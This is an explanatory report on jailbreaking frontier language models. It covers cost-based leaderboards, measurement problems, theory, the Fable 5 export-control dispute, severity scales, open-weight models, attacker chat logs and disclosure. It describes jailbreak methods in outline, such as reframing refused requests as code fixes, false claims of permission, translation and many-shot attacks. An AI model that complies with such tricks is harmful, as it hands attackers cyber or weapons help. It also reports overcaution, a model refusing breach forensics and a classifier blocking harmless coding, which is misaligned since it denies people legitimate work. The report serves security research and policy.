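"No universal jailbreak" can mean different things. Zou and colleagues called an attack universal if a single string of characters worked when attached to many different requests, and they hoped it would also work on other models. Anthropic uses "universal jailbreak" for a technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour on one model, and in its tests the technique had to work on every question. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, uses a lower threshold of 75%.

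If Anthropic and FAR.AI graded answers in the same way, a technique that got answers to seven of Anthropic's eight questions would therefore fail Anthropic's test but pass FAR.AI's threshold. The one serious weakness in the 2026 system worked on at least six of the eight questions (75%), which put it at or near that threshold.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, compares models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers collected 67 known techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. The researchers also wrote 360 harmful requests covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with little legitimate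 use, and the other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they ran it on the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
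|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per universal jailbreak is the total cost of the search divided by the number found. On Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of roughly $3,650, and the Gemini figures imply about $5,000. This calculation doesn't work when a search finds nothing. But if searches of this size found three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The researchers can be 95% confident that the average is below three, so they divide the estimated cost of the search by three to get a minimum cost per jailbreak. This minimum depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the model. The method gives no upper limit, and there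 may be no universal jailbreak to find.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to know that it is reliable. The report therefore also estimates

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the promising ones about 100 times. It also adjusts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, this gives $206, and $954 if the attacker skips the quick check. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for the same model and area, a simple average. The dollar amounts are therefore rough, though the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

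The announcement also claims that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok in every area, but the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any model. Filters may explain the biology result. On every company's system, at least 80% of the biology requests sent without a jailbreak never reached the model. Grok and Gemini let every plain cyber request through, while Fable 5 blocked every plain request in all five areas before it reached the model. GPT-5.6 Sol let most of the chemical and explosives requests through and still had no universal jailbreak, so screening requests is not the only defence that works.

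The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the expert's labour. The automatic judges missed 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the true counts are probably higher. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. The largest gap is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. Attacks that adapt to a model's replies cost more but work better on strong defences.

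The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how much expert time a jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and says the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain harmful requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The improvement seems to be concentrated where companies have invested most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

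Automation may bring those hours down again. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left out this and other adaptive methods, so Fable 5's clean result doesn't cover them.

### Why attack success rates disagree

Franco's (2026) red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, seems to contradict the leaderboard. It reports 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. Franco ran two methods in full on every model, TAP and a single persuasive message, and 2.7% of those attempts on Fable 5 succeeded.

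Both results can be right because FAR.AI looked for one technique that works on most requests in an area, and a model can give hundreds of harmful answers without having such a weakness. Nearly all of Franco's successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request, usually after a refusal. Fixed disguises, which are closer to what FAR.AI tested, worked on Fable 5 only 0.04% of the time. The studies also covered different subjects. Franco's 7,826 requests fell into ten categories, including insults and financial advice. Attempts to get misinformation from Fable 5 succeeded 22% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for those involving cybersecurity, the area the two studies most clearly share.

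Franco's figures also depend on how many judges must agree that a jailbreak occurred. Fable 5's rate is 4.5% if one of five judges is enough and 0.8% if all five must agree. The newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but better when one or two were enough. Fable 5.1 was also tested with a different attacker model from the other two, so the size of its apparent decline from Fable 5 is uncertain.

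Blank replies also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that did get a reply, the two models' success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A blank reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, but the rates among replies are more informative about what a model does once it engages with a request.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers they reviewed from one model, the chatbot had just translated the request back into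 English. The number of attempts also matters. On the same model, one attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than another's, then 50 points lower after the researchers changed how many answers each could produce and how one of them searched. The tests used small open models and only 50 requests, so the gaps may be narrower elsewhere, but the same choices affect any attack success rate.

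Even an ordinary system prompt can change how often a jailbreak succeeds. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave older open models harmless instructions to take on a particular personality. With the attack unchanged, its success rate on Llama 2 rose from 2% to 58%. In another case, an attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2%. A company that adds its own system prompt can't assume that published rates for the model without one apply to its product.

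### Can jailbreaks be prevented?

There is a theoretical argument that safety training can never be enough. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

where α is the weight of the bad source. Safety training can make α tiny. But unless it is exactly zero, an attacker can write a prompt that looks more like the bad source's text, and the model's continuation shifts towards that source. After the prompt, the odds of the bad source are

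[α / (1 − α)] × [P(prompt from bad) / P(prompt from good)]

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. The odds are about even after twenty sentences and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad source after thirty. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. Similarly, safety training increased the number of examples that many-shot jailbreaking needed but did not stop it.

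The theorem assumes that a real model behaves like such a mixture, that the two sources remain distinguishable from one sentence to the next, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It proves that a successful prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. It covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier might still block the prompt or the answer.

Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten most published defences. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks difficult, and to find and fix the serious ones before criminals find them.

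Making jailbreaks harder could be enough to prevent harms that require many steps. The most successful participant in the prototype test combined several jailbreaks and still got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model but call it illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent. An attacker also has to try many prompts, which creates more opportunities for detection through monitoring, and an amateur may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

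This reasoning is sound for amateurs working alone. It is weaker against a well-funded group, for which $14,000 is a small expense. It fails if someone publishes a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, because others can then use it without paying to find one. It also requires similar defences on every model with dangerous abilities, because an attacker who gives up on Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, or download an open-weight model and run it without any classifier.

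## How serious a jailbreak is, and what governments do about it

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it warned that people would probably find ways around some of its safeguards. Three days later, after learning of one such jailbreak, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to settle the question.

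### The Fable 5 suspension

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks found a way past them and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the government found out almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

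The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access, and he gave no reason. US export rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for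 everyone.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's case the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that it had ever refused a fix. Officials made a more serious claim to Fox Business, that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but Lutnick's letter gave no evidence for this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he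 also said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

Amazon's spokesperson told reporters only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details, so most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic and an outside expert Anthropic consulted. Still, the officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so only its safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable, and a major company was now reporting that they had failed.

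Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Its retrained classifier blocked Amazon's technique but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security for future models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

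### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and in several manual steps they turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She argues that anyone who maintains software needs to fix bugs and check the fixes, and that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defence.

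But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's account also changed in one important respect. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, mentions only the discovery of a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that the model had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that such programs, called proofs of concept, were Amazon's main concern.

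Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to refuse. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what it allows and blocks. It allows users to fix simple or known flaws. It often blocks requests to find flaws that other models could also find, but only as a precaution, and it intends to block the writing of exploits. By that list, the patches were not a jailbreak, the exploit code was, and finding the flaws falls somewhere in between. Moussouris is therefore right about most of what Amazon found, but it was not wrong to call the findings as a whole a jailbreak.

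How much the jailbreak helped an attacker depends partly on what other models could already do. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter he organised against the controls. Their signatures are weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

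The retest makes it unlikely that Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new, but it doesn't show that a better jailbreak would be harmless. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, highlights a result in Anthropic's own release documents. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself.

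### Scoring severity

Security teams have long used a shared scale, CVSS, to rank software flaws and decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar scale because nobody will ever fully eliminate them. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it is developing with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

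| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
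| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher | Already public |

The total determines the level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may then raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to stop the technique.

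The scores are added unless the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Without this rule, a technique that was famous, easy and broad would get a high total even if it gave attackers no new capability.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component that many Java programs used. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the assessors would have gone on to score the other three axes. The same output today would be a capability gain of zero, and the jailbreak would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

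If Anthropic's retest is right, Amazon's technique is also level 0, even though it was simple and newspapers had printed it. That seems sensible. But because the comparison includes other companies' models, when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model get lower severity scores. Two companies could even score their own jailbreaks at zero by pointing to each other's products, while attackers could use both. The capability axis also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices, who are more numerous.

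CNAS proposes four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's: how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many requests the jailbreak works on, and how many people can get it. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that lasts through a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself. The larger difference is that CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to do the grading, by reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on other developers' models. In June this would have given Lutnick an independent version of Anthropic's retest before he had to decide anything.

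### What follows if every model can be jailbroken

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that some jailbreak will work on any current model, but people have drawn very different policies from this.

One government response is to restrict the most capable models. The reasoning is that if safeguards can always fail, the danger depends on the underlying model, so the government should control who can use it. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer the government access up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had other tools if they did not take part. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center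 for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

Restricting a model makes most sense when it has dangerous abilities that no other model has. Restricting one over a narrow jailbreak goes too far, because every new model would fail the same test. The legal basis for restriction is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

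The signers of the open letter favoured the opposite policy, accepting the risk because other tools offer the same help. That argument works well for Amazon's technique. But they also wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. If a jailbreak gave users access to those abilities, it would no longer be true that other tools offer the same help.

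The signers' claim that blocking too much does harm is better supported. During a breach in July 2026, the main model used by the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the company's response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*.

A minimum standard for all developers would avoid some of these problems. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Attackers can choose whichever model is cheapest to break, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold between the models FAR.AI tested. "Every model can be jailbroken" is therefore a poor basis for policy on its own, because it is equally true of a model that takes minutes to break and one that takes months. A standard could set a minimum cost of breaking a model without requiring that it be unbreakable. Anthropic also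 wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, which would suit a company that already spends heavily on safeguards.

### Open-weight models

No such standard could do much about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because they can remove its safeguards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models in this form. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request when they asked directly. They then tried three jailbreaks that needed little expertise, and success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every area. The most effective jailbreak took about 15 minutes. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The jailbroken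 model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add filters. It can't add them to copies on other people's computers, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

Moussouris argues against export controls because she expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, so that the controls would hold back American defenders and hardly slow attackers. But a few months' lead could also justify a temporary restriction if defenders have a definite use for the time. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Lutnick's order worked against this by cutting off Mythos 5, the version the defenders were using.

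### What attackers do in practice

Attackers may not need an elaborate jailbreak. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Most of the attackers used closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encodings or similar tricks. Attackers usually just claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it, and the model complied.

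One person with little programming knowledge asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model wrote the basic tool before it began to object, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another attacker was looking for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. When one model refused to help, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, one without such refusals, and eventually copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

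Novices ended up with crude tools they couldn't repair, while experts built systems that broke into organisations without human involvement during the attack. This difference gives some support to the weight the CJS scale puts on help for experts.

We can't tell from the logs how often safeguards work, because the logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and someone who gave up after a refusal would leave little for researchers to find. Models did sometimes resist, for instance by demanding proof of permission before testing a company's systems. But Willison's remark in 2024 that he knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible is now out of date. Google also describes criminal services that claim to have their own AI model but run on jailbroken commercial ones.

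The logs also show a limit of the measurements of universal jailbreaks. A classifier that checks one request at a time has little information to distinguish a criminal from a legitimate security tester when both ask for the same thing. Checking who the user is might solve this, but better detection of strange prompts won't. Anthropic says it will block the riskier kinds of security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it can trust.

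### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can fix a jailbreak only if they hear about it, and most make reporting one difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared companies' terms as of August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers.

| Developer and subject | Who can report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid, with no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
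| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Rewards for findings, but no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Accepted applicants | Rewards for findings, but a confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and results |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No dedicated programme | Programmes for reporting security flaws exclude jailbreaks, where such programmes exist |

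Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

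Confidentiality makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but is harder to justify after the developer has fixed it. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and confidentiality agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn the others. Developers also grade the reports themselves, usually by criteria they don't publish, and have a reason to understate how serious they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale for this reason and want similar scales for other dangers.

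Researchers also face legal risks, because testing a model's refusals usually breaks its developer's terms of use. In 2024 some sought an exemption from the US ban on breaking digital locks, similar to the 2010 exemption for phones, for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress turned them down that October, after the Copyright Office advised that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

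Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, alert every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after a fixed delay. The CERT Coordination Center has been a clearinghouse for software security since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, though developers can ignore the reports the centre passes on.
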